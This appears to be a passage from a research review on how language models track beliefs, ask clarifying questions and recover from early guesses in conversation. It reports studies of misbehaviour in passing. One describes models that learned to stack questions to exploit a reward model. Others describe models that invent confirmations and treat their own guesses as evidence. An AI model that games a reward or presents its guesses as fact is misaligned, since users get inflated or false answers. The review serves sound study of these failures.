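| 32 billion | 83.3 | 97.9 | 75.0 | 35.4 |

When the last sentence described an action, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the object's true location in 94 of 96 passages. A reader who assumes that every character knows what the narrator knows would be expected to do the same. The 13-billion-parameter model made the opposite mistake when the sentence contained "thinks". It chose the old location in 94% of the passages where the character had missed the move, but also in 81% of those where the character had watched it happen.

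Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute this to how people use "thinks". A writer who knows that Bo went to the store will rarely write "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store", because "knows" would fit better. "Thinks" therefore often signals that a belief is doubtful or false, and models seem to have learned this association. People have it too, and in Trott and colleagues' data the verb affected human answers about as much as a typical model's.

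These results fit the idea that writers mention beliefs mainly when something about them stands out. They fit less well with the idea that models simply adopt the narrator's view, since the larger models attributed too many false beliefs rather than too few. The link to the training text is an inference, because the researchers did not count how often "thinks" introduces a false belief there. They did show that the model's internal representation of the wording affects its answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, they computed the average difference in internal activity between passages with "thinks" and passages with an action verb. Adding this difference to the model's activity on action-verb passages made it more accurate when the character had missed the move and less accurate when the character had seen it.

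The pattern arose during pretraining. Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions weakened it and training to reason strengthened it, although reasoning models were scored without being able to reason before answering. Belief tracking also developed late in the 7-billion-parameter model, which mastered most grammar within 25 billion tokens but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. This may be because ordinary text offers little help with beliefs, or because beliefs are harder to learn than grammar.

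Small differences between models in these studies shouldn't carry much weight. The 13-billion-parameter model averages 64% in the table, but it scored around 74% when Trott and colleagues tested it, among the best of their models. They tested the finished model rather than a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, and they computed word probabilities differently.

Both studies also test models only as outside observers, so they reveal little about why models struggle as participants.

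### Copying a speaker who knows more

The argument about imitation does concern participants, and the mutual-friend game shows how it works. Take the version with 16 friends each, and suppose that one of Alice's is called Jacob. Let Θ stand for the shared friend, who from Alice's side is equally likely to be any of the 16. A scriptwriter who sees both lists can have Alice name the right person immediately:

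P(Alice names Jacob | Θ = Jacob) = 1

P(Alice names Jacob | Θ = someone else) = 0

Now suppose a developer trains a model to produce Alice's lines from many such scripts, but shows it only Alice's list. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that the best possible imitator averages the expert's choices over everything it cannot see. Here that gives

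P(model names Jacob | Alice's list) = Σ P(θ) × P(Alice names Jacob | Θ = θ) = 1/16

with the sum running over all 16 friends. The model picks a name at random and is right one time in 16. A larger model or more scripts wouldn't help, because this is already a perfect imitation given what the model can see. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the expert's behavior and the imitator's the imitation gap.

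The imitator also never learns to ask which employers appear in Bob's list, because a scriptwriter who knows the answer has no need to ask. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this kind of loss with a game of doors. In the version with four doors, one door gives 1 point but needs a long code, one gives 2 points, and the other two each take away 2 points. The expert knows which door gives 2 points and always opens it. An imitator who doesn't know opens one of the three unlocked doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. A learner that discovered the code by practice could get 1 point every time, but the expert never demonstrates the code.

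### Mistaking a guess for evidence

A second problem arises once the model has said "Jacob". By Bayes' rule, a reader of the scripts should conclude that Jacob is the shared friend:

P(Θ = Jacob | Alice names Jacob) = (1 × 1/16) / (1 × 1/16 + 15 × 0 × 1/16) = 1

This is correct for a reader, because the scriptwriter chose the name knowing the answer. It is wrong for a model that has just picked the name at random. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe the mistake as conditioning on an action when one should treat it as an intervention. To condition on an action is to ask what it reveals about the causes behind it. To intervene is to set the action oneself, which cuts its link to those causes. In the usual notation, do( ) marks an intervention:

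P(Θ = Jacob | do(Alice names Jacob)) = P(Θ = Jacob) = 1/16

A model that conditions on its own words will predict that Bob confirms the match. If it also writes Bob's lines, or summarises the conversation afterwards, it may invent the confirmation. Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions, and point out that they can arise whenever the people who wrote a model's training text relied on intentions, feelings or facts that the model doesn't have access to. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't have the name of a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who write an author's name usually know it, so the model may continue as if its guess were fact.

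This complicates Andreas's argument. Pretraining rewards a model for inferring what a writer knows from the writer's words, but the same inference misleads the model when it wrote the words itself.

A clear answer from Bob largely solves the problem. If he says he doesn't know any Jacob, Alice can rule Jacob out whether or not she trusted her guess. Vague answers are riskier. Suppose the scripts are slightly less perfect, so that the first name Alice suggests is right 90% of the time. Bob replies that the name sounds familiar, which he is twice as likely to say if Jacob is the shared friend. A model that trusts its guess as if it came from a script will raise its confidence from 90% to about 95%. The correct probability rises only from 1/16 to 2/17, or about 12%.

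Ortega and colleagues simulated the effect with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. They modelled an expert who knew the best machine and chose it 60% of the time, then had an imitator play 20 rounds without this knowledge. When the imitator conditioned on its own choices, it settled on a bad machine in two of three runs and found the best one in the third. In one of the two bad runs, it played the same machine in 19 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. When the imitator treated its choices as interventions, it found the best machine in all three runs.

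Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied the same effect, which they called "latching", in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In one version of the five-choice problem, their imitator kept repeating its first random choice even after 2,000 rounds of feedback, so it was right only a fifth of the time. Small changes to the expert's error rate or the reliability of the feedback could determine whether imitation succeeded. Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. Giving the imitator a memory of its last few steps made it perform worse, because it could then copy its own earlier actions.

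Imitation worked under a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes. By analogy, scripts in which Alice sometimes names the wrong friend and Bob corrects her might make better training data than scripts in which she is always right.

### Which kinds of training would help

One solution is to collect dialogues from speakers who have only the information that the model will have. If Alice chose Jacob's name without seeing Bob's list, she was equally likely to choose it whoever the shared friend was. Her choice therefore gives no information about Θ, and conditioning on it gives the correct answer of 1/16. The friend-search chats of He and colleagues meet this requirement. The players had to ask questions, so a model could also learn useful questions from these chats.

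Keeping only successful dialogues can bring the problem back. Suppose players name friends at random and a developer keeps only the games they win with the first name. Every first guess in the data is then right, as if an all-knowing scriptwriter had written the games. Ortega and colleagues similarly point out that when a model chooses actions by assuming it will reach a goal, the assumption can give it false information about the hidden facts.

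Another solution, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, is to correct the model while it interacts. The model chooses an action, and then an expert reveals what the expert would have done instead. Training adjusts the model towards the expert's choice, but the interaction continues from the model's own action, so the model learns what tends to follow its own guesses. The expert must be able to respond to whatever the model does. A recorded script can't do this, because if the model says "Jacob" where the script has "Rachel", the rest of the script no longer fits. Ortega and colleagues describe learning such behavior from recordings alone as an open problem.

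Even this kind of teaching wouldn't produce good questions if the expert knows the answer. Ortega and colleagues show that the model picks one possibility according to its current beliefs and acts as the expert would if that possibility were true. The model would no longer be overconfident, but in the friend search it would name Alice's friends one after another, which takes longer on average than asking about employers first.

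Swamy and colleagues prove that correction during interaction can match the expert's average performance in the long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the learner can recover from early mistakes. A wrong name in the friend search uses up only one exchange, but a buyer who reveals a spending limit can't take it back. A conversation of 20 turns may also be too short for the long-run average to mean much.

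Reinforcement learning can teach a model to ask questions, provided that good questions lead to better results. Weihs and colleagues used imitation where the learner could reproduce the expert's choice and reinforcement learning elsewhere. On 13 tasks, mostly games and navigation, the combination did better overall than either method alone.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own successful actions removes the delusions in the limit, and they find that it reduces them in small models playing simple games. This differs from filtering a fixed set of lucky games because the model keeps playing, so its training continues to reflect how often its guesses fail.

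They also describe a related problem that might discourage models from asking questions. In a three-round game, a player who chooses diamonds every time always wins, a player who starts with hearts wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after starting with diamonds, so only a third of the recorded winners started that way. A model that imitates these winners will usually start with hearts, even though it would play the remaining rounds perfectly after diamonds. Similarly, a question helps only if the speaker uses the answer well, so a model that has learned from people who often don't may undervalue questions.

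### How far this applies to language models

The imitation argument applies only if hidden information influenced the demonstrator and the model can't recover it from its context. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where the observations reveal most of what matters. Imitation can sometimes work even when the expert sees more than the imitator, and *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for checking whether it can, based on a diagram of what causes what. Such a diagram can be drawn for a driver, but drawing one for an open-ended conversation would be much harder.

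The argument also doesn't explain errors that models make as observers, such as blaming Mary for buying moldy chips, because observers take no actions that they could mistake for evidence. It applies most directly to models with only pretraining and to models fine-tuned on scripts, whereas current assistants have also trained extensively on their own outputs. Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may already reduce these delusions, although preference optimisation on single replies gives a model little training on the consequences of its guesses.

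None of these theoretical studies trained a language model to hold conversations. Ortega and colleagues open with an invented dialogue in which a fast-food assistant keeps insisting that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on scripts written with an all-knowing view. The model guessed at names and hardly improved at the friend search, as it would if it were averaging over the hidden list. There is less sign of delusion, since the model's character in the published example tried a second name rather than inventing a match.

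A fairly small experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on all-knowing scripts and another on the same number of dialogues between partly informed players. They could then stop each copy after its first guess and ask how likely the name is to be right. With 16 friends and no other clues, the correct answer is about 6%, but a copy that had learned to treat what it writes as true would give a number close to 100%.

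## Does training on single replies teach models to assume instead of ask?

A model that has picked up the habit of guessing from scripts written with full information could still learn to ask in later stages of training if those stages reward asking, but they may discourage it. When a person or a judge model scores one reply at a time, a full answer based on a guess looks more helpful than a question, whose benefit appears only after the user has answered. Several groups of researchers think this is why chatbots fill in missing details themselves. The habit is well documented, and preference optimisation seems to contribute to it. The evidence that scoring single replies causes it is weaker and comes mostly from one experiment with a small model.

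### A question that pays off one turn later

Suppose a user asks for help with a text and is equally likely to want a translation or a summary. A guess is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A question costs the user 0.1 in time and effort, and then secures the right answer. Over two turns, the values are

guess: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

question: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

If training scores only the first reply, the guess still scores 0.5 on average, but the question scores 0 because it contains no answer. Training then makes guessing more likely, even though asking is worth nearly twice as much to the user. The bias gets worse if the rater doesn't know what the user wanted, since a fluent summary looks fine to anyone who has seen only the request for help.

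Even over two turns, asking is better only when the model's best guess has less than a 0.9 probability of being right. The calculation also treats a wrong guess as final, but a real user can reply that they meant a translation. If that correction reduces the value of the exchange by *r* and then secures the right answer, guessing first is worth 1 − 0.5*r*, which beats asking whenever *r* is below 0.2. The case for asking therefore depends on how well a conversation recovers from a wrong guess. A one-line translation is easy to correct, but a long report built on the wrong assumption may take a lot of work to fix.

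Scoring single replies doesn't have to discourage questions. A rater who imagines the rest of the conversation can score the question 0.9 straight away. Some reward models even score questions too highly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes models that learned to stack several questions in one reply because the reward model gave such replies high scores. This happened whether training covered single replies or whole conversations.

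### Counting grounding acts

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models ask less than people, using 300 conversations from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. In each, one speaker had an expert role, such as teacher. At every one of the expert's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages for three grounding acts.

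A clarification checks what the other person meant. For example, when a student claims to be the leader of the class, like a president or mayor, the teacher asks "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more information, and an acknowledgement such as "I see" only signals understanding. Putting "OK" in front is one way to tell the two kinds of question apart. "OK, do you mean a head girl?" sounds odd, so the question is a clarification.

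On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the experts' to contain a grounding act. In emotional support, 27.9% of the human supporters' messages were follow-up questions, compared with 10.8% of the model's, and the model never asked for clarification. But the gap varied a lot between settings. In the English lessons, the model asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did (11.6% versus 12.0%).

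A model can also ask often but at the wrong moments. Shaikh and colleagues scored how well models and people agreed on where to use each act, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.11 for follow-up questions and almost exactly 0 for clarifications. People compared with each other scored about 0.37 in emotional support. When a prompt told GPT-3.5 to ask more, follow-up questions rose to 42.3% of its messages, 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. Their agreement score rose from 0.12 to 0.26, but the score for clarifications did not improve.

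To look for the cause, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and tested it at ten points during supervised fine-tuning and ten during preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning had no measurable effect on agreement with people, but preference optimisation steadily lowered it for all three acts. The preference data was mildly biased against questions, which appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. A reply containing a question was therefore the preferred one about 43% of the time, and optimisation can greatly amplify a bias of this size.

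However, this experiment provides better evidence about when the model used grounding acts than about how often. In the published results for emotional support, preference optimisation reduced follow-up questions from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, and clarifications, though still very rare, didn't fall. Another set of models did use fewer grounding acts after training on people's preferences. Shaikh and colleagues also didn't test a comparison model trained on preferences about whole conversations. Raters may have marked questions down because the prompts were already clear, or because weaker models asked more questions. The results therefore suggest that the preference data of the time was harmful, but they don't show that scoring single replies was the cause.

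### What happens in real chats

Experts in a support chat are expected to ask questions, so they may be a demanding standard for a general assistant. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real ChatGPT and Bing Chat use. They also labelled MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

Their best-known finding, that models asked for clarification a third as often as people (in 2% of turns compared with 6%), compares assistants with users, who have different jobs in the conversation. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns. But models provided more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants, and users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model, compared with 3% with a person. Even these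 comparisons are loose, because MultiWOZ covers narrow tasks such as booking a hotel.

Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a user's message corrected or reworded something rose from 12% to 30% if their previous message had done so too. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard throughout.

The researchers used the same logs to build RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages. The model should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or just answer, depending on the message. Seven models scored 23% on average, below the 33% that random choice would give. They nearly always just answered, so they were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question but asked appropriately on only about 2% of the others.

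Some of the expected answers are debatable. They are based on what the original user did next, which a small model was trained to predict. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing clarification, but a list of common causes is a good reply to someone who is only curious. The models' real failure rate is therefore probably lower than 98%.

Models from 2026 still rarely ask for missing information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked something important. The tested models asked a question in fewer than 11% of such cases, and larger models were no better. The full evaluation covered seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Users contribute to the problem because of the curse of knowledge, leaving out details they assume the model already has.

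### Early guesses that stick

If models recovered easily from wrong guesses, it might not matter much that they rarely ask questions. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by taking complete instructions and having a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. The simulated user mentions the melting last, so a model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say three hours and then have to correct its answer.

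Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived one piece at a time. Scores fell only about 5% when models received the same pieces together as a list, so the rewording explains little of the drop. With instructions arriving piece by piece, the models' best attempts became only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, assume the missing details and then build on those assumptions. In a further experiment on four of the tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6% when the user repeated everything in a final message, still well below the 93.0% it scored with the full instruction from the start.

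The simulated user revealed the next piece whether or not the model asked for it. A model could reply "go on" every time without penalty, so the test measures how well models wait and revise but provides little evidence of whether they ask. Early guesses also carried no direct penalty. On tasks with a right answer, a correct attempt at any point ended the conversation successfully, so models effectively had several tries and still did worse.

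Newer models have improved somewhat. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same design and scored models from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o.

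Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the drop in scores. They replaced each of these replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a small gain given that the five models had lost nearly 0.19 on average. Removing earlier replies helped a lot on tasks that involved calling software functions, but it made programming worse, presumably because earlier drafts contained useful work. On tasks with a right answer, the change made about half of the failed conversations succeed and 15% of the successful ones fail. A model's early guesses therefore do real harm in some conversations, but they don't explain most of the average loss.

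Other researchers offer different explanations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models are capable enough but misread what the user intends. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that, for some systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, much of the loss in performance appears as soon as the question is reworded into conversational clues, even if the clues all arrive together.

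Whatever the cause, training can restore most of the performance that small models lose when a task is spread over several turns. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees the task in a single message, and the student learns to match it while seeing the same information over several turns. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This suggests that they could already solve the tasks and needed practice doing so when information arrives late.

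### Scoring a reply by what follows it

If single-reply scores hide the value of a question, one remedy is to score each reply by the conversation it leads to. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this with a simulated user. The model first writes a candidate reply to the conversation so far. GPT-4o-mini then plays the user, with a goal that the model can't see, and the two continue for a few turns. A scoring function rates the whole conversation, and the average over several such continuations becomes the value of the candidate reply. If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* the candidate reply and *f* a simulated continuation, then

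value(*m*) = average over *f* of *R*(*h* + *m* + *f*)

*R* = task success + engagement − min(λ × tokens, 1)

A judge model rates engagement from 0 to 1. The last term penalises length, and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. In the translation example, a question would now score well, because the simulation runs long enough to include the user's answer and the correct result. The researchers use the values to choose good conversations for the model to imitate, to rank pairs of replies for preference optimisation, or to provide a reward for reinforcement learning.

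They trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it with simulated users on three tasks. The table compares one trained version with the original model and with the original model given a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions.

| Task and measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a document (similarity to the target text, 0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code (% passing the tests) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
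| Solving mathematics problems (% correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

Wu and colleagues report that this version beat the better baseline by 18.5% on average. Because the starting scores were low, this is only two to four points per task. Conversations also became shorter. In mathematics, the model wrote about 2,400 tokens per conversation, compared with 3,400 for the original. Ratings of how interactive the model was rose far more than task performance, but the training had rewarded engagement directly.

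The experiment most relevant to the diagnosis compared rewards on the document task. One version scored success, length and engagement straight after the reply, and the others scored them after one, two or three further turns. Scoring later worked better on all three measures. Because every version used the same measures, the difference supports the idea that scoring too early was part of the problem, at least for one small model and one kind of task.

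A coding example shows how the rewards differ. The simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never requested. The trained model first asks about such choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because the first was wrong and the second contained no code. The question scored much higher only on the rewards that accounted for later turns.

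The researchers also had 201 online workers each write a document with one of the three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model and took 10.4% less time. They were also faster than those who used the prompted model, which one participant described as asking the same questions over and over. Another participant also complained of having to repeat information to CollabLLM.

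### Learning when not to ask

A model that has learned to ask may also ask when it doesn't need to. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on questions about short passages, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it answered 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%.

This trade is worthwhile only if enough requests are unclear. With the values from the translation example, a question gains 0.4 on an unclear request and loses 0.1 on a clear one, so CollabLLM does better than the original model if more than about 11% of requests are unclear. If the penalty for each question were 0.3 instead of 0.1, that threshold would rise to about 43%. Zhang and colleagues count more than half of real requests as lacking something important, which favors asking at either penalty, though not every missing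 detail leaves the model with only a 50% chance of guessing right.

More recent methods try to teach models when to ask and when to answer directly. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards the model only if its final answer is correct, and gives more reward for asking fewer questions. Answering directly gets the highest reward when the request is clear, but usually fails and gets no reward when information is missing, so the model learns to ask in those cases.

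Zhang and colleagues built their training data from 4,680 detailed requests to the commercial assistant. They removed information step by step, so that a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user has the full request and reveals a missing detail only when asked for it. Another model proposes several questions at each stage of the conversation, and the method scores each one by the details it uncovers and by how good the final answer could then be. The model in training learns to prefer the higher-scoring questions at each stage. The simulation and scoring happen before training, so no simulated user has to run while the model learns.

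The trained version of Qwen3.5-27B obtained missing information on more than 88% of vague requests without asking too many questions about complete ones. It also improved on two other tests that it hadn't trained on. But the training data has a weakness similar to that of the all-knowing scripts, because the model that proposes questions can see the missing details. It might suggest asking whether the user wants bullet points about economics, which scores well only because the proposer knew the answer. A model that learns from such questions could ask less relevant ones than it would if the proposer hadn't seen the details either.

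Deciding to ask and choosing a good question seem to need separate rewards. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), one part of the reward depends on whether the model asks when a request is ambiguous, and another on how much the answer helps. The model asked far less often without the first part. Without the second, it still asked at the right times, but its final answers were worse. Sometimes the model asked a question and then supplied a plausible answer itself, without waiting for the user. This resembles the errors that Ortega and colleagues call delusions, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence.

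Learning when to stop asking is harder still. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which the model learned to ask one question and then answer in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its average reward was still 0.88, so the reward alone did little to reveal the problem. A model trained with another reinforcement learning method had a higher reward, 0.92, but asked the right number of questions in only 34% of the cases that needed three, compared with 67% for a model trained only to imitate examples. Training on whole conversations therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns to ask enough questions.

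Tests have begun to measure this directly. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen et al., 2026) scores a dialogue much as the translation example does. It gives 1 point for identifying what the user meant and subtracts points for every token the assistant writes and for unhelpful or redundant questions. It compares the result with that of a planning program that has information on which questions separate the possible meanings. Models that identified the user's meaning about equally often could differ substantially in how efficiently they did so and when they stopped.

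### How real users differ from simulated ones

People may dislike answering questions, but the CollabLLM study can't show how much. Its participants were paid and had to exchange at least eight turns with the assistant, so a question delayed them less than it would delay someone who wants a quick answer and can leave. Questions could also make mistakes easier to miss. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that answering questions makes people feel understood, which could lead them to check the final answer less carefully.

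Simulated users are also unusually good at answering questions. The one in CollabLLM has a definite goal, and Zhang and colleagues' simulated user always has the missing detail and gives it truthfully when the model asks the right question. A real person who wants a laptop may not have decided on a budget, or may name one and then prefer something more expensive. Besides the general risk of adapting too closely to a single partner, training with such cooperative users could teach a model to overestimate the value of asking. Ta and colleagues' simulated users, by contrast, sometimes say they are unsure, contradict themselves or change the subject. The less often a question produces a useful answer, the more readily a model should guess. If a question carries a penalty of 0.1 and works only half the time, and the model otherwise has to guess, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.65.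 That is still better than the 0.5 for guessing at once, but by much less than if the question always worked.

All these methods are also limited to teaching models to ask about a task. The user wants the assistant to know the budget or the format, and has no reason to hide it. A seller does have a reason to hide their lowest price, so a direct question may get a false answer or none. A model can also ask excellent questions about a laptop without noticing that the buyer wrongly believes more memory will speed up the internet connection. Models must sometimes volunteer information too. In SOTOPIA-TOM, they have to decide what to share and what to keep private, and failing to inquire is only one of the ways they fail.

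Even a correct answer doesn't automatically become common ground. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) studies assistants that compress past conversations into stored notes and use them in later sessions. A note that a user prefers short reports may be accurate, but it doesn't record whether the user and the assistant agreed to keep this report short. An assistant that treats the preference as an agreement may cut, without asking, a section the user was counting on.

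## Does it help to make a model write down what each party knows?

In Ackerman's control experiment, adding a list of each player's knowledge and beliefs to the prompt removed most of the models' errors. An obvious next step is to have the model write such a list itself before it answers or speaks. Developers can train a model to do this or simply prompt it to. Prompting works well for questions about stories but helps less in conversation, where a model also needs facts that it can't get by taking notes.

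### Hiding what a character missed

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a two-prompt method called SimToM in *Think Twice*. The first prompt asks the model which events in a story a particular character knows about. The second contains only those events, followed by the question. They tested the method on ToMi, a set of short stories in which people move objects between containers. On questions about false beliefs, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 25.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, to 87.75%. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised accuracy to 74.25%, so filtering the story scored 13.5 points higher than ordinary reasoning.

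The second prompt was essential. GPT-3.5 scored 67.25% with no special method and 81.0% with SimToM, but only 58.75% when it had to filter the story and answer in a single prompt. With a single prompt, the whole story stayed in the context, and the model often gave the object's true location. When people did the filtering, GPT-3.5 scored 96%, so most of SimToM's remaining errors came from poor filtering.

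SimToM handles one character at a time. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymbolicToM, a program that keeps a separate graph of facts for each character, and for what each character thinks every other character believes. In one story, Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob moves it to a box. The program reads the story one sentence at a time and works out who witnessed each event. It updates a graph only if every character whose view it represents was a witness. Bob's graph therefore has the celery in the box, but the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes still has it in the basket. To find out where Bob thinks Alice will look, the program gives a language model the sentences that the second graph is based on and asks where the celery is.

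On three sets of more complicated stories, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 58%, 62% and 97% to 100%. But the program needs *n*ᵐ graphs for *n* characters and *m* levels of belief, so five characters require 25 graphs at two levels and 125 at three. The program also assumes that everyone in a place sees everything that happens there. This is reasonable for a small place like a kitchen, but Sclar and colleagues point out that it isn't for a large one like the USA.

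Both methods need a text that includes what a character missed, which a participant in a conversation doesn't have. Thought Tracing, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to a participant's situation. It keeps several hypotheses about someone's state of mind and gives more weight to those that fit the person's behavior. In the earlier example, Tom goes out to the garage with his keys the day after Anna sold the car. Suppose he is equally likely to have heard about the sale or not, and would go with probability 0.8 if he hadn't heard and 0.1 if he had. Seeing him go then raises the probability that he hasn't heard from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

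### One record for the whole scene

In *Social World Models*, Zhou and colleagues propose a format that covers all the characters at once, the Structured Social Simulation Analysis Protocol (S3AP). For each time step, it records the state of the environment, what each person observes, and what each person does. Mental states such as beliefs and goals go in the observations, with a label to show that nobody else can see them. The story about the car could look like this:

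| Time | State before anyone acts | Anna's observations and thoughts | Tom's observations and thoughts | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The car is in the garage | Sees the car and wants to sell it | None | Anna sells the car |
| Tuesday | The garage is empty | Knows that she sold the car | Hasn't heard about the sale and thinks the car is in the garage | Tom goes to the garage with his keys |

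Much of this table is inferred. What Tom knows isn't in the story, so whoever writes the record has to guess it from the keys. If the writer assumed that Anna had told him, the record would contain a mistake that the story didn't.

Zhou and colleagues had one model write the record without seeing the question, then gave a second model both the story and the record. The baseline was the second model with the story alone, and it reasoned step by step in both cases. They used five tests and seven models, with o3 writing the records, and accuracy improved in 30 of the 35 combinations. The largest average gain, 11.1 points, was on FANToM, the test with conversations that people leave and rejoin. The share of conversations for which o1 answered every question correctly rose from 41.5% to 62.3%, a gain of about a dozen conversations in a sample of at most 64.

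On HiToM, which asks about beliefs about beliefs, the average gain was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. S3AP has no separate entry for what one person thinks another believes, so the model still has to work this out. Records can also introduce errors. On ParaToMi, a reworded version of ToMi, they corrected 69 of o1's wrong answers but made 10 correct answers wrong.

The benefit seems to come from the content of the records rather than their format. S3AP normally uses JSON, a data format common in programming. On 100 ParaToMi questions, GPT-4o scored 85% with the story alone, 88% with JSON records and 89% with the same information in a bulleted list. The figures for o1 were 88%, 91% and 92%.

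The comparison with the baseline may slightly overstate how much the records help. The model that wrote them also received instructions for each test, for example that people who leave a FANToM conversation can't hear the rest of it. The published prompt for answering questions contains no such rule. Some of the gain may therefore come from the rule, which a developer could simply add to the question.

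### Writing a good record is a separate skill

Without records, o1 scored 83.5% on ParaToMi and o3-mini did slightly worse. But o1's score rose to 93.3% with its own records and 94.3% with o3-mini's. The one-point difference is about six of 600 questions, too few to show that o3-mini's records were better, but the result suggests that a cheaper model can write them about as well.

By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 answered ParaToMi questions better than o1 or o3-mini, but its records were the worst of the five models compared. GPT-5 rated the records by comparing them with versions that people had corrected. R1's records averaged 0.49 out of 1, and o3-mini's averaged 0.71. These ratings are rough, because people agreed with GPT-5 only 70% of the time about which of two records was better.

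Most of the remaining mistakes come from errors in the records. Zhou and colleagues examined 64 wrong answers where o1 had written both the record and the answer. They attributed 79.7% to a failure to represent the scene correctly and only 7.8% to faulty reasoning from a correct record. This fits the result with human-made filters in *Think Twice*. The model reading the record also has to be good enough to use it. Among Qwen3 models, the two largest gained 13 to 14 points from o3's records, while the two smallest gained only 1 or 2.

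Strong models no longer need much help with simple stories. In *Active Confusion Expression in Large Language Models*, Du, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 scored between 94% and 98% on three tests that use such stories, without any record. Their method scans a model's written reasoning for words such as "tricky" or "confused". When one appears, it interrupts the model and inserts a description of where everyone and everything is. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gained 3 to 7 points with this method and wrote 18% to 34% fewer tokens. Qwen3-32B, a newer model of the same size, gained less than two points on any test.

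Models can still improve on harder cases. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, did much better on questions about beliefs when researchers told it in the prompt who had access to what. But a model that has trouble working this out itself may well make the same mistakes when it writes its own record.

### Predicting how the other person will react

Zhou and colleagues also used S3AP in conversations, where each turn takes three steps instead of one. An agent first drafts a message. A model then predicts the next state of the scene, including how the partner might interpret the message, and the agent uses the prediction to revise its draft.

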